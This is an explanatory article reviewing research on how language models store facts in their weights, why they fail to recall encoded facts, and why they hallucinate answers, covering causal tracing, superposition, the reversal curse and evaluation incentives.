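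The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some ask when a bridge opened or a university was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's field of research and one example of that person's work. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions. For instance, a question belongs in the third tier if a model with 32 billion weights answered it correctly and one with 7.6 billion did not.

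After removing 89 flawed questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(number of weights) + constant

Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. The fitted line accounts for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy, but it gives only a rough estimate of a model's size from its score. A threefold difference in size changes the score by only about 8 points, so the 90 percent prediction band extends about threefold in either direction. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that scored 82.6 percent, the band runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion weights. Only two or three of the open models were large enough to help fit the line at its upper end.

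Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their total number of weights predicted Li's scores better than the number used per token. This fits a controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which models with 32 experts used under 9 percent of their weights at a time but lost only about a quarter of their storage capacity.

Li's main claim is that some abilities are compressible, so better training can over time fit more skill into the same weights, while arbitrary facts can't be compressed this way. For example, a model that learns the method for adding numbers can use it on sums it has never seen. But if a club could have been founded in any year between 1500 and 2025, the year carries about 9 bits of information, and no amount of reasoning can supply it.

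Other researchers have proposed a "densing law", under which capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If it applied to obscure facts, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 points a month on Li's test. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a fixed size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on the GPQA Diamond science questions but by only 0.03 on SimpleQA's short factual questions, for which Li had scores from just ten models.

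### How well the claim holds up

The first version of the study, from April 2026, had serious faults. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran Li's code and found that it raised negative scores to zero, although Li's paper said it did not. This made small models look better and pushed up the estimates for large ones. They also judged 131 questions ambiguous or wrong. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan don't trust the lower number either, and take the drop as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models.

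Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, that nobody had reviewed the work before its release, and that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The current version uses simpler scoring and reports bands instead of single numbers.

The trend over time stayed flat in every check that Sturgeon and Chan tried, with the monthly change always within 0.4 points of zero. They allowed for differences between developers and model families, left out the open models that Li had used to sort the questions, and scored the answers with and without the error. They add that nobody meant the densing law to cover factual recall, so Li's result limits the law's scope without refuting it.

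Testing a model's answers still measures storage only indirectly, because a model may refuse to answer or, as Calderon and colleagues found, fail to recall a fact it has encoded. Li's estimates fell from about 1.3 trillion weights for Claude Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model. If newer open models also refuse more often, refusals could hide real growth in knowledge. That seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because the trend was also flat in the first version, which penalised wrong answers and so favoured models that refused.

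Li attributes the flat trend to facts being incompressible, but this sets only a minimum number of weights for a given number of facts. It doesn't show that current models are near that minimum. Many obscure facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in a real model's training data, among a great deal of text that is useless for learning them. The biography experiments suggest that a model trained this way stores much less than 2 bits per parameter. Developers might therefore fit more obscure facts into the same number of weights by repeating them more often or marking good sources, and the trend may be flat simply because they have had little reason to try.

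## How does a model find a stored fact?

A model recalls a stored fact through the same calculation that produces every other word. The question has to trigger the recall, because no separate program searches the model's weights for the fact. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Most of the models whose internals researchers have examined to study recall have between 16 and 48 layers.

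Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model starts with a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. Every layer then adds two things to each token's vector:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Tower" can receive information from "Eiffel" but not from "city". The feed-forward part, also called an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token, "of", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Paris" can get the highest probability only if information about the tower has reached that vector.

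### Gathering the subject

A model can first combine all the parts of a name at the name's last token. In "Eiffel Tower", "Eiffel" alone might refer to the engineer Gustave Eiffel, and "Tower" alone might refer to the one in London or Pisa. In the early layers, attention brings information from the earlier tokens into the vector at "Tower". Feed-forward layers then add what the model has stored about the whole name.

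Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, explained how a feed-forward layer could do this. Leaving out a minor term, its output is

output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Here *x* is the token's vector, each *k* is a key and each *v* is the value paired with it. The product *x · k* is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and the function *f* turns negative results into zero. So when a key matches the input, the layer adds that key's value to the token's vector. In the simplest case, one key would match the Eiffel Tower and its value would contain Paris, iron and 1889.

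A feed-forward layer resembles a memory in its arithmetic, but it does not keep each fact in a separate slot. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 training passages that most activated each of 160 keys, and the students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to time ranges such as "between 3 pm and 7". A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the word ranked highest in the layer's output was not ranked highest by any single value in that layer.

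The later paper *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined the vector that builds up at the last token of a name. The researchers translated that vector into the words it most resembled. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's vector resembled "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, it resembled "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When the researchers switched off the feed-forward output in ten consecutive early layers, that share fell by about 88 percent. Switching off attention instead lowered it by less than 30 percent.

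### Picking out the city

By the middle layers, the vector at "Tower" holds many attributes, but only one completes the prompt. To find out how the model selects it, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words that express the relation, such as "is in the city of", lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject at later layers lowered it by up to 60 percent. The final token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the attribute itself later.

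Attention layers carry out most of this last step. In 68 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the right answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31 percent for feed-forward layers. The attention layers also did more than pass on the subject's most prominent attribute, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. For 30 percent of these extractions, the researchers found an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, whose weights linked the subject to the answer. Some factual knowledge is therefore stored outside the feed-forward layers.

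The study covers only prompts that the models answered correctly, so it doesn't show what goes wrong when recall fails. Its three steps are still the standard account. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this general picture "canonical" but notes that later work found several mechanisms whose contributions add together.

### Causal tracing

A vector may contain a fact that the model never uses. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the internal states that actually affect the answer. The method runs the same prompt three times:

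1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model can hardly tell which landmark the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish.

If *P* is the probability of the right answer, the effect of that vector is

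effect = P(restored run) − P(corrupted run)

For example, one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, but only 0.001 after the corruption. If restoring one vector brought the probability back to 0.5, that vector would carry much of the information needed for the answer. The researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer to map where restoration helps.

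Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 statements in a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. Corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected so close to the answer.

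Meng and colleagues concluded that the model's middle feed-forward layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when processing the last token of the subject's name. To test this, they changed the weights of one of these layers to insert new facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test, the altered model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

### Does the location of a fact matter?

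If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing the model there should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for editing this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact explained another 0.1 percentage points.

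Edits by Hase and colleagues had an average success score above 96 percent at every layer they tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But they found the same lack of connection between tracing results and edit success with other editing methods, models and measures of success, so the near-perfect scores probably don't explain it. A better explanation is that changing an answer doesn't require changing the stored fact, just as an engineer can cut off a town's water at many points along the pipe without touching the reservoir. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact.

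The traces also vary between facts and between models. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that many facts do not produce the pattern that Meng and colleagues saw in their averages. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models again relied on early feed-forward layers, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. The four models described in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and one of the paper's two ways of disabling attention barely affected the Qwen results. The difference between model families is plausible but needs testing on larger models.

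*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for instance, the researchers gave some layers the vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

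The researchers did this with 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which each have about 8 billion weights. The route to an answer took an average of about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vector as one. A third of the routes in Llama and 79 percent of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For about 80 percent of facts, the researchers also found a second route, which was usually longer and ran through deeper layers. It is unclear whether the models use these second routes normally or only when someone interferes with the first.

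Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". They suggest that editing works by changing a step that recall has to pass through, wherever the knowledge is stored. This fits Hase and colleagues' results well, but Hochman and colleagues ran no editing experiments to test it. Their method treats attention and feed-forward parts as one unit, so it can't settle the question about Qwen either.

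### Is the feed-forward layer a store or a selector?

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) question whether feed-forward layers need to store facts. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented subjects, each with up to 16 attributes. The models learned to encode all of a subject's attributes in its starting vector, and the feed-forward layer only picked out the one requested. The researchers then froze that layer and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded new facts. The frozen layer retrieved many of these facts without further training, so it had learned how to select a requested attribute rather than the facts themselves.

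This agrees with Basareh and colleagues' finding that a small model can keep almost all its facts in its embedding table. But a large model has no single starting vector for a name of several tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower", so it has to build one in its layers. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that feed-forward layers can also store facts efficiently. They calculated the layers' weights directly from a list of facts. The layers worked inside a transformer and used close to the theoretical minimum number of weights.

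Both experiments show only what a transformer can do, and commercial models may work differently. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined five real models and found that they could often read a subject's attributes from its vector with a simple linear formula, which worked better in the middle and later layers than at the start. That fits the older account, in which layers add the attributes step by step. The 88 percent drop in GPT-2 suggests that feed-forward layers supply most of them. A large model may well use some feed-forward layers mainly to store facts and others mainly to select them.

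### Superposition and interference

With so many attributes in one vector, the model needs a way to keep them apart. If every concept had its own direction, at right angles to all the others, the model could read each one without interference from the rest. But a vector of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 such directions, and a model has to represent far more concepts than that.

Models get around this limit by using directions that are only roughly at right angles, which researchers call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a tiny model fitted five concepts into two dimensions by arranging them like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is present at full strength, a reading of its neighbour gives 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) instead of zero. This arrangement appeared only when the concepts were rarely present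 and so seldom interfered with each other.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, write the result of reading concept *i* as

reading = vᵢ · vᵢ + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ

The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference summed over every other concept *j* that is present. Two random directions in *N* dimensions typically have an overlap of size about 1/√N, which can be positive or negative. Because the positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, the interference from *m* other concepts is about √(m/N).

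Suppose a vector has 10,000 dimensions and 100 other concepts are present, all with a strength of 1. The interference is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so a signal of 1 stands out. With 100 dimensions, the interference is about 1, as large as the signal. A weakly stored concept with a strength of 0.1 would be lost even in the larger vector. Halving the interference takes four times as many dimensions.

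Real concepts, however, are not random directions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the usual scaling results depend on how often different concepts occur. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that concepts that never appear together can share space with little trouble, because the model never has to read them at the same time. Related concepts are more likely to cause errors. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave their small models too few dimensions, 78 to 84 percent of the wrong answers were true of the right subject but answered a different question. Such a model might name the Eiffel Tower's builder when asked for its city.

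Smith and colleagues looked for signs of interference in real models by asking 38 of them for academic references on 24 topics. Across 16 of the models, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60 percent of the variation in the quality of the references. This result would be expected if larger models have less interference and frequent topics have stronger signals. But they did not measure interference inside the models, and they acknowledge that other explanations could also fit the result.

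### Unlike a database, and unlike remembering

A transformer's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris depends on many weights in several layers, and those weights also help to produce other facts. A database of landmarks, by contrast, would have a row for the tower. An administrator could correct or delete the city in that row, and another column could give the source.

A model also keeps no record of where it learned a fact. Training adjusts the same weights for every page and keeps no list of the pages. Without a search, a model asked for a reference has to generate it from its weights, like any other text. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model that Smith and colleagues tested, gave nine references on political science. Eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication.

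A database searched for a tower that doesn't exist returns no rows. A transformer's last step always spreads a total probability of 1 over its vocabulary, so some token always gets the highest probability. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) likewise defines a stored fact by requiring only that the right value score higher than every other value. "I don't know" is scored against other possible outputs in the same way, although Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals of whether a model recognises a name.

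People, like language models, mix up related facts, and most know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without remembering how they learned it. But they can sometimes recall the occasion, such as a school trip or reading a particular book, and use it to check the fact. A model's weights hold no comparable memory of reading a page. People can also keep trying when they can't immediately recall a name. A standard transformer puts each token through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard, so it can use more computation on a hard question only by generating more text.

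## Why do models fail to recall facts they have stored?

Calderon and colleagues found that when leading models from 2025 made mistakes about obscure subjects, the cause was more often failure to recall a stored fact than missing knowledge, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Researchers used to blame such mistakes mostly on missing knowledge.

### Five kinds of result

Their WikiProfile test checks whether a model has encoded a fact by giving it a passage to complete, and whether it can recall the fact by asking four questions, two in each direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro built most of the test. It picked out names, dates and other details from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and wrote the questions about each, including a multiple-choice version of every recall question. It then searched the web for other possible answers, and a fact was dropped if even one of its questions was ambiguous.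 The researchers removed the last faulty items by hand, which left 2,150 facts.

Calderon and colleagues put every question to 13 models from Google and OpenAI eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers. They then sorted each model's facts into five profiles:

| Profile | What the model can do | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
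| Encoding failure | Neither complete the passage nor answer the questions | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | Complete the passage, but not answer the questions even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Recall with thinking | Complete the passage, and answer the questions only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Direct recall | Complete the passage, and answer the questions without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
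| Inference without encoding | Answer the questions with thinking, but not complete the passage | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98 percent of the facts, and GPT-5 had encoded 95 percent. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but could not recall 26 percent of the facts, compared with 34 percent for GPT-5. Thinking reduced these shares to 11 and 12 percent. Developers have released several stronger models since, so current rates may be lower.

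Larger models seem to recall facts better as well as store more of them. Among the facts that each Gemma 3 model had encoded, the share it could not recall even with thinking fell from about 90 percent in the smallest model to 41 percent in the largest. In Gemini 3 Pro it was 11 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve recall. They point to recall failures rising from 13 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 32 percent in the largest. But a fact counts as a recall failure only if the model has encoded it, and the smallest model had encoded very little.

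### Rare facts

A fact's popularity affects recall much more than encoding, at least in the leading models. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. But without thinking, it recalled only 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. For every rare fact missing from its weights, it had stored about six others that it could not recall directly.

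A likely explanation is that a rare fact appears in only a few training passages, so the model learns to produce it only after similar text. The question's wording seems to matter little. In a comparison of questions that borrowed Wikipedia's phrases with questions in everyday language, none of the 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference. But both kinds of question lack the related people, places and dates that surround the fact in a training passage. When a fact's signal is weak, those details may help the model distinguish it from other stored facts that interfere with it.

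Smith and colleagues expressed the effect of rarity as a formula, based on the 8,913 academic references that their 38 models produced. A high score required a real publication, correct details and relevance to the topic. They then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores of 16 dense models, which use all their weights for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of weights in billions and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, an online catalogue. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The catalogue lists 1,222,665 works on climate change, so for a model with 70 billion weights the calculation is

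1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 6.087 − 5.19 ≈ 0.34

and σ(0.34) is about 0.58. For biometric voter registration, which has only 171 works, the same model should score about 0.19. The coefficients also imply that a model needs about twice as many weights to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many publications.

Model size and topic explain only about 60 percent of the variation in scores, so predictions for individual models are rough. For example, the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 averaged 0.61 and 0.45. The lead author co-founded the service that checked the references, but in a separate check against human reviewers, the service never passed an invented reference as real.

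The study cannot distinguish failed recall from missing knowledge, because a model may invent a reference in either case. But it shows that larger models can give correct references to more obscure work. The references that Llama 3.1 got right had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-weight version and 806 for the 405-billion-weight version.

### Reversed questions

A model can also fail to recall a fact because the question reverses the order used in the training text. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, each worded in 30 different ways. Some facts were always stated with the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For these, the model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time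 when given the name. For facts always stated with the name first, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one when given the description.

The same kind of model can easily reverse a sentence in its context window, so it does not lack the logic. The problem probably comes from training, which teaches the model to predict each token from the tokens before it. A sentence that starts with the piece of music and ends with the composer helps the model learn to recall the composer from the music, but not the music from the composer. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, which is trained to fill in gaps using the text on both sides, answered about 80 percent of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none correctly.

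More training text does not fix models' failure to recall facts in reverse, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions.

The gap between recalling a fact in its original direction and in reverse is smaller for real facts than for invented ones, probably because some text states real facts in both orders. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,000 celebrities and their parents. Given a celebrity, such as Tom Cruise, it could name the parent, in his case Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79 percent of the time. Given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts in the original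 direction and 74 percent in reverse. Thinking narrowed that gap from 9 points to 2.

The gap largely disappeared when models could choose the answer from a list. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed multiple-choice questions than on the forward ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had learned the connection in both directions and failed only to recall it in one. But the list may let models avoid the reversal. Suppose a model has to say which band Bobby Paterson helped to form, and Love and Money is one of the options. The model can start from the band's name and recall its bassist, which is the original direction. Recognising the answer shows that the fact is in the weights, but not that the model has learned it in both directions.

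### Answers that stay hidden

Another way to find stored facts is to examine a model's internal vectors while it considers possible answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this with three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing right answers with wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

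Two acceptable wordings of the right answer and five wrong answers make ten pairs. If the right answer scores higher in eight of them, *K* is 0.8.

The researchers calculated *K* from two kinds of score. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call an answer true. The internal score came from a simple classifier that they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal vectors. They say a model has "hidden knowledge" if the internal score gives a higher *K* than any external score.

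They had each model generate 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The internal *K* was on average 40 percent higher than the external one, but the difference ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. On 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list.

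The classifier learned from about 2,000 other questions, so it may have picked up general signs of a plausible answer as well as stored facts. But it could only use information in the vectors. Choosing each model's final answer by the internal score improved accuracy by a relative 12 percent, so some of that information was useful.

### Could the models be guessing?

WikiProfile's encoding test gives a model a passage of 116 words on average, which may be enough to guess the missing detail. The instructions for choosing facts exclude easy cases, such as a country that follows the word "Johannesburg". But they also recommend "tennis player" as the ending of a sentence about a named British professional, and a model could sometimes guess that. If many facts were this easy to guess, the test would overstate how much the models had encoded.

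The small models provide some evidence against this. Gemma 3 1B had the same passages but passed the encoding test for only 14 percent of the facts, so most can't be easy to guess from a basic grasp of language. A leading model can guess much better, though. A stronger check would count how often a model could complete passages about events after its training ended. Calderon and colleagues report no such check.

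The stricter pass mark for recall explains only part of the gap. GPT-5 still fails to recall 17 percent of the facts it encoded when it is scored only on the two questions in the original direction.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested for guessing more directly. They gave 16 open-weight models only the first token of the right answer. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. But a first token can also help a model guess. Someone who doesn't know where the 1900 Olympics took place may well say Paris after hearing that the city starts with "P".

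The researchers separated the two effects by comparing the right first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and that the model had rated about equally likely. The four models tested continued more confidently from the right token on 60 to 67 percent of the questions, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The models therefore had some knowledge of the answer beyond the hint, but the preference is modest, so guessing probably accounts for some of the corrected errors. Models also rarely found the right token unaided, because they were usually more confident in their own wrong one.

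Both studies compare such failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison is loose because, even in people, tip-of-the-tongue states make up only a minority of the cases in which someone recognises an answer they could not recall (*Knowing Without Naming*, 2026).

### Why thinking helps when there is nothing to work out

Thinking before answering helps models recall single facts, even though the questions need no intermediate steps. In models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had found were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with less than 20 percent of the facts that were not encoded. The benefit was greatest for rare facts and reversed questions. Gemma 3 models, which were not specially trained to think, became less consistent when told to reason step by step.

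*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons for the improvement. The first is extra computation, since each token a model generates requires another pass through its layers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

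Filler text never quite matched real thinking, which also brings up related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash first answered incorrectly. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With thinking switched off, it again named Birendra when given the facts from this list with the answer removed, but it named the wrong king when given filler text of the same length. Related facts helped more than filler across both question sets.

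This kind of priming can also mislead a model, because it may invent the related facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of final answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. This is partly because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, false facts still lowered accuracy, but by less.

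### Training a model to recall

Training can improve a model's recall without teaching it the facts it will need. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more probable. The models answered factual questions without thinking, and a second model marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training questions.

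Accuracy on the test questions still rose by a relative 27 percent on average. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, improved from 30 to 46 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Before this training, the models could already produce most of the same answers within 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning mainly turned correct answers that the models rarely gave into their most likely ones.

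Some of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer the test expects. But training on one set of questions also raised scores on others, so this is unlikely to explain all of it. The most useful training questions were ones a model had failed 128 times in a row, because it occasionally got them right during training and could then build on that success. Scores barely improved on SimpleQA, where the original models scored below 6 percent and so produced very few right answers for the method to reinforce.

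Further training can make recall worse. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model further on one narrow field lowered its score on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, from 65 to 44 percent. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. This suggests the model could still recognise facts it no longer recalled, although the multiple-choice tests covered different facts from TriviaQA.

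### Facts that a model never stored

Many obscure facts are not stored in models' weights at all. Even the rare facts in WikiProfile appear in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, and Calderon and colleagues describe the facts they test as relatively prominent. Li's test uses more obscure facts, and it excludes AI researchers because their field is too easy to guess from where they publish. Scores on Li's test rise with a model's size but have barely improved over time among models of the same size. If failed recall were the main problem on that test, better training should have raised the scores.

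The reference study found a similar limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with just 32 works in the catalogue. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on that topic. Their published, rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, so the estimate is very rough, but either figure is many times the size of any model they tested.

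These findings are compatible with WikiProfile's results if larger models store rarer facts than smaller models do. Gemma 3 4B failed to encode 57 percent of the WikiProfile facts, so missing knowledge was its main problem. Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly all of them, so most of its errors were failures of recall. On sufficiently obscure facts, missing knowledge is probably Gemini 3 Pro's main problem too.

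The two kinds of failure may also be less distinct than the five profiles suggest. A model that has seen a fact only a few times may produce it after a full paragraph of context but not in answer to a short question. Li asks only short questions, so some facts that seem to be missing may instead be weakly stored.

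## Why do models invent answers instead of saying they do not know?

Many models give a plausible answer when they never stored a fact or cannot recall it, instead of saying they do not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

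Their explanation has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that pre-training leads a model to make some false statements even if everything in its training text is true. The second is about incentives. Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests give points only for right answers, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added experiments. Three of the four authors were working at OpenAI when they wrote the first version.

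### Producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

The mathematical part starts with the task of sorting true statements from errors. Half of the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

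Kalai and colleagues then prove that a model's errors in writing depend on its errors in sorting:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes something false. The fraction is tiny when there are far more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text.

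The 2 comes from the two ways a model can sort statements wrongly. If it accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a probability above the threshold, so it will write the statement at least twice as often as the statement appears in the task. If it rejects a true statement, it has given that statement too low a probability. A model with a small δ still writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. But few of these statements are true, so most of the ones it writes are false.

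An unknown birthday shows how the formula works. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the task, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. A model that picks dates at random has about the same error rate, because it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

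Spelling has patterns, so a model that has read enough text can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and seldom writes the second. Birthdays have no such pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help a model predict another person's.

### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem estimates how often a model will face questions like this. It applies to a base model, which has finished pre-training but not post-training. If the training text contains *N* statements of such facts, then with a probability of at least 99 percent

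error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, 364 for birthdays. So if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear over and over again.

The formula builds on a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how likely the next observation is to be something new. If a fifth of the birthday statements so far are about people who appear once, roughly a fifth of further statements will be about people who have not appeared at all. Even a model that perfectly remembered everything it had read would have to guess those dates, so the formula does not mean that models forget whatever they have read only once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some learning method could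 keep errors down to about this level, so the bound is nearly exact for an ideal learner. Real models should do worse because they also fail to recall facts they have stored.

The 20 percent figure is an approximation that holds only with a lot of data. With 1 million statements, the square-root term is about 0.12, and the guaranteed minimum is only 8 percent. With 100 million, the minimum is about 18 percent.

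The proof also makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- Users' questions resemble those in the training text.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The right answers are random and independent of one another.
- The model fits its training text well, so δ is small.

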